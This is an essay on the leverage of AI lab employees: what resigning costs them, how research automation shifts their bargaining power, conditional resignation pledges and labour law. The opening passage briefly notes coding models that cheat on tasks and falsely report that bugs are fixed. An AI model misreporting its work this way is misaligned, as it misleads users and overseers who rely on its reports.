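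Some safety work is hard to separate from the product. In 2022 researchers on OpenAI's alignment team helped train the language model GPT-3 on people's judgments of its answers. People preferred the answers of a small version trained this way to those of the original, which was more than 100 times larger, and OpenAI soon used a similar method to make ChatGPT. If those researchers had left in 2021, the company would have lost much of its future business. The same is true today of people who stop coding models from cheating on their tasks, because customers complain when a model's output falsely reports that a bug is fixed.

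It is different for a team that studies whether some later model might deceive its makers, or one that advises against releases. Their work may be more important for the world, but it mostly gives managers reasons to wait. If OpenAI did disband its preparedness team, which it denies, its managers thought they could do without that team in its existing form, so a threat to resign would have put little pressure on them. In the bargaining model, L may be negative for these people, in which case management would benefit from their resignation.

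Safety staff can avoid this by doing work that the product depends on, but then they are helping to build what they are worried about.

### When models do the research

On 16 September 2026 CNN reported that employees of AI companies expected to lose their leverage as models got better at training and improving themselves. A researcher who had recently left a leading company said "you'll be able to replace many of the staff with models". Staff told CNN that this was one reason they were speaking up now. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes the report at length.

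Labs' own models already write most of their code and do a growing share of their research. In June, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) described company data showing that models had sped up coding, debugging and research at Anthropic. FAI expected the labs' "effective" workforces, counting AI agents, to reach tens of thousands within a year or two and then hundreds of thousands. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a chart showing that AI spending per researcher roughly quadrupled between July and late August. He guessed that the jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

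Rising spending could mean that models are replacing researchers, or that each researcher now directs many models and would be a greater loss than before. Dean's figures are just as ambiguous. Discovery Loop says its people are at least ten times as productive as those its founders have seen elsewhere, and that its agents have run more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement. The start-up is hiring, so it has good reason to exaggerate. But if its people are even five times as productive, losing one of its 43 would be like losing five elsewhere.

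Suppose a researcher spends eight weeks of a ten-week project writing code and running experiments, and the other two choosing what to try and judging the results. If models make the eight weeks' work almost instant, the researcher can handle five projects in the time one used to take. The lab can use that extra capacity only if it has enough computing power. The table, which again uses invented figures, shows what happens when 60 of a lab's 100 researchers resign.

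| What each researcher can handle in ten weeks | Projects the lab's computers can support | Projects before the resignations | Projects afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 200 | 100 | 40 |
| Five projects, with models doing the routine work | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Five projects, with models doing the routine work | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| Models do everything | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In the second row the lab loses nothing, because its research is limited by computing power and 40 people are enough to keep the machines busy. In the third row the resignations do five times as much damage as in the first. This is a reason to think automation will strengthen the staff's position for a while. The fewer tasks are left for humans, the more research stops when those tasks aren't done. The last row shows what the people who spoke to CNN feared. A lab could move from the third row to the fourth quite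 suddenly, so employees might have the most influence shortly before they lose it.

If a lab always has more ideas than it can afford to test, losing some researchers won't slow it down much. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training, mostly for experiments and other work that never became a released model. But a large budget is weak evidence that computing is scarcer than talent. Airlines spend more on fuel than on pilots, yet they can't fly without pilots. Someone also has to decide which experiments to run, and a lab that chooses badly can waste far more than a good researcher's salary.

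How much a lab loses when researchers leave depends partly on how easily it can substitute computing for people. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They measured the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of computing to people when people become 1% more expensive relative to computing. One method gave about 2.6, meaning that labs can swap one for the other fairly easily. But when they accounted for useful experiments having to grow along with the largest models, the estimate was close to zero, which would mean that a lab needs both in nearly fixed proportions.

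If the higher estimate is right, a lab can make up for resignations by buying more computers and running more models on them. If the lower one is right, it can't, and the damage depends on which input the lab was already short of. The estimates draw on only four labs over ten years, and nearly all the data comes from before models could do research themselves. Staff can't tell from these estimates which row of the table applies to their lab. Their managers may have a better idea, since they can see whether computers are idle or projects are waiting for them.

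Automation has already made people who mainly write code easier to do without than they were in 2024, while those who choose a lab's research direction will probably keep their influence for longer. Safety staff could gain or lose influence. As models do more of the research, a lab needs people who can tell whether the models are doing it honestly, and OpenAI's emergency pauses depend on having someone competent to investigate. But if a lab comes to trust another model with that judgment, it will have much less reason to mind when those people leave.

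## What resigning costs an AI lab employee

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He left with no Anthropic shares because he had worked there for four months and employees' shares began to vest only after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Managers who receive a threat to resign have to guess how many signatories would do what Coxon did, and they can start by estimating what each person would lose.

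### Unvested shares

AI labs pay much of their researchers' income in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages. At American technology companies, vesting traditionally takes four years, with a quarter of the shares vesting after the first year and the rest in monthly or quarterly instalments. Anyone who resigns before the end loses the unvested shares. Labs have shortened the initial wait to attract recruits, and in December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abolished it.

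How much an employee loses by resigning depends a great deal on where they go next. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher earns $500,000 a year and has $2 million of shares due to vest over the next two years.

| What the researcher does | Salary over two years | Shares over two years | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | $1 million | $2 million | None |
| Joins a rival lab on the same terms | $1 million | $2 million | Nothing |
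| Spends six months looking, then joins the rival | $0.75 million | $1.5 million | $0.75 million |
| Joins a charity | $0.4 million | None | $2.6 million |

An employee who objects to one lab's military contract can move to another lab without losing much. Someone who objects to the whole race to build more powerful models gives up far more by leaving, because that objection also rules out every well-paid alternative.

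Rising share prices make even moving to a rival expensive. If the researcher's unvested shares have grown fivefold since the company promised them, staying is worth $11 million over the two years. The rival's offer is still worth $3 million, so leaving costs $8 million. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. Even allowing for the new shares it issued, an employee who joined in early 2025 would give up many times what the company originally offered. A rival could match that, as Meta did for a few people in 2025, but it probably wouldn't for a typical safety researcher.

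Some employees hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a price set in advance. Many American companies give people who leave only 90 days to use their options. A departing employee may then need a lot of cash to buy the shares and pay the tax before they can sell any.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Until May 2024, those who refused, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which the journalist Kelsey Piper thought was "likely worth millions of dollars". Piper revealed this in Vox, in a report that Willison quotes.

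Departing employees had 60 days to sign. Because OpenAI was a private company, they could normally sell their equity only at occasional sales it organised, and it could exclude people from those sales. Even someone who kept their shares might therefore worry about annoying the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million. He was still bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

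Sam Altman wrote in response to Piper's report that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism, and it dropped the ban from its standard departure papers. Kokotajlo kept his equity after all. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former employees sell shares on the same terms.

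While these agreements were in force, OpenAI had much less reason to fear bad publicity from a joint resignation. Twenty safety researchers might have left over a release without saying why, because speaking would have cost them most of their savings. The agreements also made any threat less believable, since leaving and speaking freely cost far more than the pay and unvested shares that people normally lose.

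Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 one of its co-founders wrote that people who had signed them were free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how a critic disputed that account, citing former employees who said the gag clauses were explicit.

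Under OpenAI's current policy, somebody who resigns keeps their vested shares and can criticise the company, but can't reveal confidential information. They could call a release reckless, but probably couldn't publish the test results that convinced them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage critical risks. A lab may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, or to managers who can deal with it, but the law doesn't protect them if they tell a newspaper.

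### What Anthropic's flotation changed

When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its 5,300 employees held shares worth about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). The average is misleading because at least 400 early employees had more than $100 million each. But *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (International Business Times, 2026) indicates that nearly every employee was worth at least $1 million on paper.

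They could turn only some of this into cash. Eligible employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, and will be able to sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that current and former employees, consultants, directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares immediately. These were worth about $26 billion at the offer price of $83. The company will release the rest in stages.

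These restrictions, called a lock-up, are easy to confuse with vesting, but they have a different effect on someone who is thinking of leaving.

| Kind of share | Can the employee sell it now? | What normally happens if they resign |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested | No | They lose it |
| Vested but locked up | No | They keep it, and wait |
| Vested and released | Yes, within the company's trading rules | They keep it |

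Employees who stay don't get their locked-up shares any sooner, so the lock-up makes it harder to leave only because they can't yet spend the money and can't be sure what it will be worth. Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026) reports that the share price fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 five days later. Shares worth $5 million at the offer price would have been worth $4.4 million at the low and $6.4 million at that close. Advisers told The Information that Anthropic employees were very confident in the company but wanted to sell their shares as soon as they could.

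An employee with $5 million of vested shares could have sold $500,000 worth, before tax, on the first day. That would support most people for several years while they looked for other work. Savings make a threat to resign more believable because the employee can afford to carry it out. But like a job offer, they also make the employee more likely to leave even if the company gives way. Employees who joined mainly for the money (the "IPO hopefuls" in the headline of *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan 2026) may leave once they have sold enough shares, and no concession about safety would keep them.

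Employees who still hold shares would also bear some of the financial damage they caused. Based on Fore's figures, staff own about 15% of Anthropic by value. If a mass resignation reduced the company's value by $10 billion, employees, including those who had refused to take part, would lose about $1.5 billion in total. Some colleagues would resent that and might try to talk the others out of resigning.

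The rules on selling shares also make it hard to build up savings before resigning. Huxiu cites a Business Insider report that after the first two selling periods, most ordinary employees must use preset trading plans, which fix in advance when and how much they sell. They must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum. American law bars people from setting up a trading plan while they know something important that other investors don't, and a secret agreement among 200 people to resign could well count. Employees who want savings before they threaten to leave should therefore arrange their sales before anyone asks them to join.

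Giving shares away doesn't entirely remove the financial pressure to stay. About half of Anthropic's employees have taken part in a scheme in which the company donates one share for every share they pledge to charity. An employee who would happily live on a modest salary may still hesitate to give up unvested shares that could pay for malaria treatment or safety research. Paying safety staff only in cash would avoid this, but would leave them poorer than their colleagues when shares are rising, unless the lab raised their salaries to compensate.

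### Visas and non-compete clauses

Resigning could force some employees to leave the country. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for researchers to stop work collectively, cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated elsewhere. Some of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents. Those on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, have up to 60 days after they resign or are fired to find a new sponsor, switch to another immigration status or leave the country. Changing jobs can also set back an application for permanent residence.

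A famous capabilities researcher could get an offer from a rival within days. A junior safety researcher has fewer places to apply, and if 50 colleagues resign together, they will all apply to the same places during the same 60 days. Joint action makes most of the hardships of protest easier to bear, but it makes finding a new job harder.

A charity could help by promising jobs in advance. People who already have an H-1B usually don't need to go through the annual visa lottery again, so they mainly need an employer who can file the papers quickly. The work would have to be genuine. Salaries for 50 researchers at $200,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is a lot for most charities but not for a group of donors who hold Anthropic shares. Without such an arrangement, a list of people willing to resign will probably contain too few foreigners, so managers may underestimate how many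 of their staff object.

Non-compete clauses also limit an employee's outside options, by stopping them from joining a competitor for a set period. These clauses are void in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so a researcher there can resign and join a rival immediately. British courts will enforce clauses they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind used six-month clauses for some researchers in Britain and clauses of up to a year for senior ones, and kept paying the researchers during that time.

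A paid year off under a noncompete clause causes little financial hardship, but a year is a long time in AI, and a researcher's knowledge may be out of date when they return. The clause also reduces the company's loss, because the researcher can't take fresh ideas straight to a competitor. DeepMind staff in London are therefore in a weaker position than similar staff in San Francisco, even if they are just as willing to leave. The clause should matter less to somebody who wants to join a university or a government institute, since neither is likely to count as a competitor.

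### The argument for staying

Many safety staff would find it hardest to give up the influence inside the lab that they joined to have. If they leave, the lab may hire less careful replacements or leave their positions unfilled.

This is often a good argument. An employee who investigates alarms during training runs may be the only person awake who understands what the model is doing. Anthropic's employees also receive a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain limited matters, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. If the staff who care most about safety resign, the remaining voters may be more willing to side with the founders.

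But people who believe strongly in their own influence will find it difficult to threaten to leave. Suppose a threat has a probability s of working. If it works, the concession does an amount of good G. If it fails, the staff go, and the world loses V, the good they would have done by staying. Leaving money aside, the threat is worth making when

s × G > (1 − s) × V

If a threat to resign has a one in four chance of working, the concession has to be worth more than three times the influence that safety staff are risking. Managers can make the same calculation. If they know that their safety staff place an enormous value on that influence, they will expect the staff to stay after a refusal, and the threat becomes less likely to work.

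The argument for staying can also go too far. Suppose a lab skips one safety test, and an employee stays to make sure it doesn't skip two. The next year it skips two, and the employee stays because the lab now seems to need careful people even more. If the reason for staying looks stronger whenever the lab behaves worse, nothing the lab does could persuade the employee to leave.

The influence an employee gives up by resigning depends on how much difference they make compared with whoever would replace them, and this can change over time. If a company keeps ignoring its safety staff, that is evidence that the difference is small. An employee could check by listing the decisions in the past year that would have gone differently without them. They could also write down, before the next dispute, what would convince them that their influence had run out. If the list is empty and they can't think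 of anything that would convince them, they are probably staying for reasons other than influence.

Labs use the same reasoning about themselves. A current Anthropic employee, whose post Fortune (2026) quoted in September, said companies keep building AI that they think could cause human extinction partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. So an employee may stay for fear of being replaced by someone worse, while the company keeps going for fear that a worse one would take the lead. Employees and companies might all be right about who would replace them and still prefer that everyone stopped.

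Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had probably made a positive difference at the company but regretted not leaving earlier. He had been considering leaving before the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He also warned those who stayed that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a lab. That makes it hard for current employees to judge V fairly.

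### What researchers say and what they do

The best-known surveys of AI researchers' attitudes to objectionable work are about the military. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less troubled by researchers working on software for military logistics.

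For *Cool Projects* (2020), Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals at American companies how they felt about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. Most felt positive or neutral.

A manager could learn little from either result about who would resign from a lab today. Both surveys date from 2019, when few respondents had tens of millions of dollars in shares, and many of Zhang and colleagues' respondents worked at universities. Respondents could also say they opposed autonomous weapons without giving anything up. The CSET answers suggest that a lab's wider workforce might have fewer objections than its published researchers, although the two surveys asked different questions.

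Apparently no one has published a survey of whether staff at the leading labs would resign over a release or a training run. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a similar survey, on whether they would stop capabilities work for some months if enough colleagues did the same. The organisers would have to verify respondents' employment without the employers finding out who took part, a problem the proposal does not fully solve.

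Some employees say that money barely affects them. In an online discussion about conflicts of interest, one Anthropic employee wrote that they had pledged half their shares to charity, and that the shares' value hardly crossed their mind when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. They thought friends, status and a secure job were much larger sources of bias. Another participant replied that people often don't notice what influences them. Even if the employee is right about the money, people also lose friends and status by resigning.

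People's actions are harder to dismiss, but there are few cases. Kokotajlo had already decided to leave when he risked most of his wealth for the freedom to speak. Coxon gave up shares, but he had been at Anthropic for only four months and still had his OpenAI equity. Neither offered to stay in return for a change of policy.

Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's warning but stayed at the company, according to Fortune (2026). The employee who wrote about less responsible competitors also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression, and it conflicts with the fear that people stop worrying after a few years at a lab. If it is right, the people whose departure would hurt a lab most already share the concerns that made Coxon resign, and they stay for reasons other than a lack of worry.

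## How employees can commit to leaving together

The two Anthropic employees who publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed might have resigned if 50 colleagues had been about to leave with them. Since resigning alone rarely changes anything, many people may be willing to leave only if enough others do, and they have no easy way to find out who else would.

### Why willing people may all stay

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described each person in a group by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the idea to strikes, and expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones. At an AI lab, a researcher on a work visa would probably have a higher threshold than one with savings and a green card.

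Suppose 100 researchers all object to the same decision. One will resign whatever the others do, so that person's threshold is 0. Another will resign once one colleague has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on up to somebody who will leave only after the other 99. The first resignation sets off the second, which sets off the third, until all 100 have left.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher would still resign, but nobody would be willing to leave with only one colleague gone, so the other 99 would stay. This small change in one person's threshold reduces the number of resignations from 100 to one.

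A manager at the second lab would probably conclude that one disgruntled employee had left and everyone else was happy. Granovetter warned against inferring what people want from what their group did. The small number of resignations over Google's classified Pentagon agreement is therefore weak evidence that few people at Google were willing to leave, though it isn't evidence that many were.

The model also works for less tidy groups. If r(t) is the share of people who have left by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then

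r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the departures stop when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried this on 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was just under about 12.2, only around six people acted. When it was slightly larger, nearly everyone did. A survey that found the average threshold at a lab would miss this completely.

The outcome is a bit less fragile in practice because real people are less rigid than the model. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces the fixed thresholds with probabilities. At one of the paper's settings, somebody who needs two others to go first will act about 45% of the time after seeing only one go. The altered group of researchers has two such people, so there is roughly a 70% chance that at least one of them leaves and restarts the chain of resignations. But the simulated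 people could change their minds later, and a researcher who can't easily undo a resignation will probably wait for more colleagues to leave first.

Departures spread over many months are also hard to interpret. After Timnit Gebru left Google, several people followed over 14 months, and a colleague wondering whether to join them could easily have mistaken each departure for ordinary turnover.

### A pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures

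Under a conditional pledge, each researcher agrees to resign if at least 50 people sign, so nobody has to go first. Anyone who resigns under the pledge will leave with at least 49 others, so the 50 people with thresholds of 49 or less can all sign safely. Once they resign, the person with a threshold of 50 will follow, then the person with a threshold of 51, and so on until everyone has left. The outcome no longer depends on whether one person's threshold is 1 or 2.

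More generally, a pledge set at k signatures can take effect if at least k people have thresholds of k − 1 or less. In the altered group, a pledge set at three would work, but one set at two would fail because only one person is willing to leave with a single colleague.

In these examples, exactly 50 people can safely sign a pledge set at 50, so it fails if any one of them doesn't sign. In Granovetter's bell-curve group, about 97 of the 100 members have thresholds below 50, so the pledge could still succeed if nearly half of them forgot or refused to sign.

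A pledge to resign that takes effect only if enough colleagues sign is what economists call an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use the same arrangement when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. It protects people from resigning alone, but if more are willing to sign than are needed, they may still be tempted to leave the risk to others. If 97 researchers are willing to sign and only 50 need to, each can hope to keep their job and shares while colleagues force the company to change course. Raising the threshold to 90 makes each signature matter more, but the pledge then fails if eight of the 97 decline.

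### Pledges that tech workers have signed or proposed

American tech workers published a pledge in December 2016, a month after Donald Trump was elected president. The signatories refused to build a database of people based on their religion or to facilitate mass deportations, according to the opening reproduced in the Software Ethics Casebook's *Never Again pledge*. *Tech Leaders Cite Armenian Genocide in Pledge Rejecting Registries* (2016), from the advocacy group ANCA, reports that they also promised to resist the misuse of data inside their companies and to resign as a last resort.

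More than 50 people helped to organise the Never Again pledge, including Liz Fong-Jones, who two years later announced the red line over Dragonfly. The pledge's *About the pledge organizers* explains that they checked signatures by hand and wrote a specific promise because "empty gestures" can stop people from doing anything useful. They thought that making the promise in public would help people keep it. They also warned that signatories could lose their jobs, and asked supporters not to pressure anyone.

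Thousands of people signed the pledge, but each promised to resign even if nobody else at their company did, so it offered no protection to those who would leave only if many colleagues left too. The pledge was also never clearly tested, because the government didn't build the religious registry. No wave of resignations followed when Microsoft kept its contract with the immigration agency ICE in 2018, but a signatory could reasonably have argued that providing ICE with ordinary office software wasn't facilitating mass deportations.

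*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published in May 2026, proposes that researchers pledge to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading lab make the same pledge. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but only work on safety, so the pledge is closer to a research strike than a joint resignation.

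A website would collect real names and keep them secret unless the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, it would publish the tally for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". The author hopes the totals would impress governments even if too few people signed for the pledge to take effect, since signing is riskier than adding a name to an open letter. Publishing the tallies could backfire, because a tally of three at a lab with thousands of employees would reassure its managers that a mass resignation was unlikely.

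Another proposal, from later in 2026, is for a shared agreement to resign if a lab crosses certain red lines. Everyone would sign the same text, because an employer can't easily act on hundreds of slightly different promises. A third party would keep the names confidential, tell the employer how many people had signed, and perhaps decide whether the company had crossed a line. The number would also help outsiders, who might doubt a lab's advertised concern for safety if none of its employees had signed.

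### Where a pledge can fail

Organizers of a resignation pledge need to check that signatories work at the lab. If the pledge takes effect at 50 signatures, a rival or a prankster could push it past that number with invented names, and real employees might resign with a dozen colleagues instead of 49. Organizers could send a code to each person's work email, but the employer can read that account. A lawyer who inspected payslips in person would leave fewer records, though this would be slow and would exclude anyone who didn't trust the lawyer.

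The list of signatories would be valuable to managers, and labs have employees and AI models that are very good at breaking into computers. A leak at 20 signatures would expose those 20 people before enough others had signed to protect them. Cryptography can't stop a signatory from telling a friend, but it can help protect the list itself. The organisers could split the key among the signatories so that reading any of the list requires 50 pieces. Callisto, an American non-profit, has used a similar method for reports of sexual assault, which stay sealed until more than one person names the same attacker.

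**Withdrawal.** People's circumstances change, and the May proposal would let them revoke their pledges. This makes signing easier but weakens the guarantee that others will leave. If each signatory has an 80% chance of resigning, a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures will produce an average of 40 resignations, too few for people who were willing to leave only if 49 others did. The organisers would have to wait for about 70 signatures to be fairly sure of 50 departures, and for more if a single event, such as a large bonus, might tempt many people to back out together. They could also close withdrawals some weeks before the deadline. No court would force anyone to resign, but the organisers could ask for a deposit that goes to charity if the person stays.

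Managers can also use a public tally to see how close the pledge is to taking effect. If the count stands at 52, they need to win over only three people.

Researchers at the Chinese labs Alibaba and DeepSeek could face attention from their government as well as lose their jobs, and they have few examples of successful collective action. If the pledge requires N signatures from each of the seven labs, any one lab can block it. If each lab independently had a 70% chance of reaching N, the chance of all seven doing so would be about 8%. Leaving out the Chinese labs improves the odds, but some Western researchers would then refuse to sign because they don't want to give China the lead. The same problem exists among American companies. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the labs they trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would also need researchers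 at xAI to join.

**Deciding that the company crossed the line.** The May proposal doesn't require this decision because only the number of signatures matters. The resignation agreement does, and an outside arbiter without access to the test results would have to rely on the company's own account or on leaks from employees, who would be breaking their confidentiality agreements. Staff might do better to ask the lab to accept the arbiter and give it access in advance. The lab might well refuse, because agreeing would mean admitting that the threat was serious.

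### How hospital doctors did it

When Czech doctors threatened to resign in 2010, their union collected the notices and announced how many it had, so each doctor could see that thousands of others were committed. Czech law also helped to synchronise the resignations, because an employee's two-month notice period starts on the first day of the month after notice is given. Notices handed in at any time in December would all take effect on 1 March, and the doctors kept their salaries until then.

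Czech hospital doctors won a pay rise in February 2011, although only about a quarter of them had joined the collective resignation. It added roughly 5,000 to 8,000 crowns a month (about €200 to €330 at the time) from March. Their threat was believable because they had submitted notices and because nearby hospitals in Germany and Austria paid much better.

South Korea's trainee doctors coordinated far more completely but gained much less. In February 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol's government announced that medical schools would admit 2,000 more students a year, on top of the current 3,058. The trainees argued that this would lower the quality of teaching without attracting doctors to the specialties and regions that lacked them. Critics thought the trainees were protecting their future incomes. Trainees at the five largest hospitals in Seoul, where they made up well over a third of the doctors,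 agreed to hand in their resignations by 19 February and stop work the next morning. Within about three weeks nearly 12,000 trainees across the country had left, more than 90% of the total.

Managers had little reason to doubt that the trainees meant it. Trainees had won a similar dispute in 2020, when a strike of about a month led an earlier government to shelve a smaller increase. But this time the government ordered hospitals not to accept the resignations, told the trainees to return, and threatened them with suspended licences and prosecution. While they were officially still employed, they couldn't legally work as doctors elsewhere. Hospitals postponed operations, the army lent some of its doctors, and nurses took over some of the trainees' tasks. In May the government confirmed about 1,500 extra places for 2025. It lifted the orders in June, but most trainees stayed away.

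The government did not restore the old quota for 2026 until April 2025, about two weeks after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office for declaring martial law. Most of the trainees went back that September, after losing a year and a half of training. In 2026 Yoon's successors approved a smaller increase, to begin in 2027.

In the bargaining model's terms, the Korean trainees had pushed p close to 1, and the government still preferred to bear the loss. Expanding the medical schools was one of Yoon's main policies and was popular with voters, whereas the Czech doctors were mostly asking for money. A pledge can convince managers that employees will leave, but it can't make managers care more about losing them.

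An AI lab cannot refuse a resignation, but it can make the employee leave sooner than planned. Most American employees can quit or be dismissed without notice. If 50 researchers hand in notices dated six weeks ahead, the company can cut off their computer access that afternoon, as Google in effect did when Gebru offered to discuss a leaving date. Managers might not do this to 50 people, because it would bring forward the loss they hoped to avoid, but the researchers should be ready for it.

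### What American law lets employees bargain over

A union can provide an organiser, a strike fund and some legal protection to employees who threaten to leave together. The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The union can raise other subjects, but the employer may decline to discuss them, and the union can't lawfully strike to force an agreement on them. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a company did not have to bargain over closing part of its business purely for economic reasons, though it did have to bargain over the effects on its staff. Judges would probably see the release of a model as the same kind of business decision.

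Safety staff could still bargain over discipline, which is a condition of employment. A contract might protect somebody from being punished for refusing to work on weapons. Newspaper unions have won a comparable right for reporters to take their names off articles they object to. Staff could also bargain over pay and severance, so a union could ask for a researcher's shares to vest in full if they resign after the lab releases a model without outside testing. That clause wouldn't give the union a vote on the release, but researchers would lose much less money by carrying out a threat to resign.

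The Act excludes supervisors, so a lab can fire a supervisor for joining a union. The definition covers people who use independent judgment to hire, fire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct others. A researcher who is called a team lead but only suggests experiments to colleagues may not count as a supervisor. The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who make and carry out their employer's policies. In 1980 it applied that exclusion to professors who largely ran their university's academic affairs. Safety staff who won control over releases might therefore lose the law's protection.

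Employees have some legal protection even without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers at a Baltimore machine shop who were fired for walking out because it was too cold. Those workers were protesting their own working conditions, however. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, on the grounds that they were concerned about the residents rather than themselves. A safety researcher who protests that a model could help terrorists is more like the nurses. Staff would be safer if they also complained about something that affected them directly, such as pressure to sign test reports they disagreed with.

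Employers can permanently replace strikers under a 1938 ruling on a dispute at Mackay Radio and Telegraph, which had flown in operators from other cities to cover for strikers in San Francisco. The company lost the case because it had singled out union activists when deciding whom to take back, but the Court remarked that it could have kept the replacements. Strikers who are permanently replaced are still entitled to return when a suitable vacancy opens. If they are striking over an employer's breach of labour law, such as firing an organiser, the employer must give them their jobs back when they offer to return.

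The 2026 resignation agreement was proposed mainly because these rules made a union look unpromising. The concerns were that a union couldn't negotiate strategy, many senior researchers might be excluded, and people on visas would be afraid to strike. Matt Bruenig, a lawyer who used to work for the labour board, largely disagreed in a public reply and persuaded the agreement's author that a union was possible.

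Bruenig has a decent case. Union contracts in other industries require just cause for dismissal, help employees with their immigration status, and guarantee severance. These protections address much of what makes researchers afraid to act. Permanent replacement is also less of a threat to a researcher whom a lab spent a year trying to recruit than to a cashier. But the limit on compulsory bargaining would still apply, so an American union could make it easier for staff to resist a decision about a model without gaining a right to negotiate over the decision itself.

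### What counts as a trade dispute in Britain

British law protects a union from being sued over a strike only if the strike furthers a trade dispute and the union has held a proper ballot and given notice. The dispute has to relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms and conditions of employment, dismissals, discipline, or how work is allocated, so political strikes don't qualify.

The most useful precedent dates from 1977, when a broadcasting union planned to stop the BBC from transmitting football's FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal stopped the union because its members had no dispute with the BBC about their jobs. But Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that the outcome would have been different if they had first asked for a contract term excusing them from broadcasts to South Africa and the BBC had refused.

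That reasoning would suit AI researchers well. They could demand that no employee should have to work on the Pentagon's systems, which looks like a dispute over duties, whereas a demand that Google stop selling to the Pentagon looks political. But relying heavily on this reasoning would be risky for unions. In a later case, one of the law lords said that a union couldn't turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute just by asking the employer to write it into people's contracts, and Parliament has since tightened the definition of a trade dispute by adding "wholly or mainly".

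### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at DeepMind's London office began organising after Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The union drive became public on 5 May 2026, a week after Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon. The employees asked managers to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They hoped to form the first union at a leading AI lab.

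Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and American militaries;
- the return of the old promise not to build AI weapons or surveillance tools;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds.

Reports that DeepMind workers had voted by 98% to unionise were misleading, because only employees who already belonged to the CWU could vote. Carroll (2026), in *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise*, dates the vote to April, while the union's statement dates it to early May. The union has not said how many members took part. If 100 had voted, as a hypothetical figure, they would have been about a tenth of the workforce the union wanted to represent. Google was fair to tell Nolan that there had been "no vote to unionize" at that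 stage.

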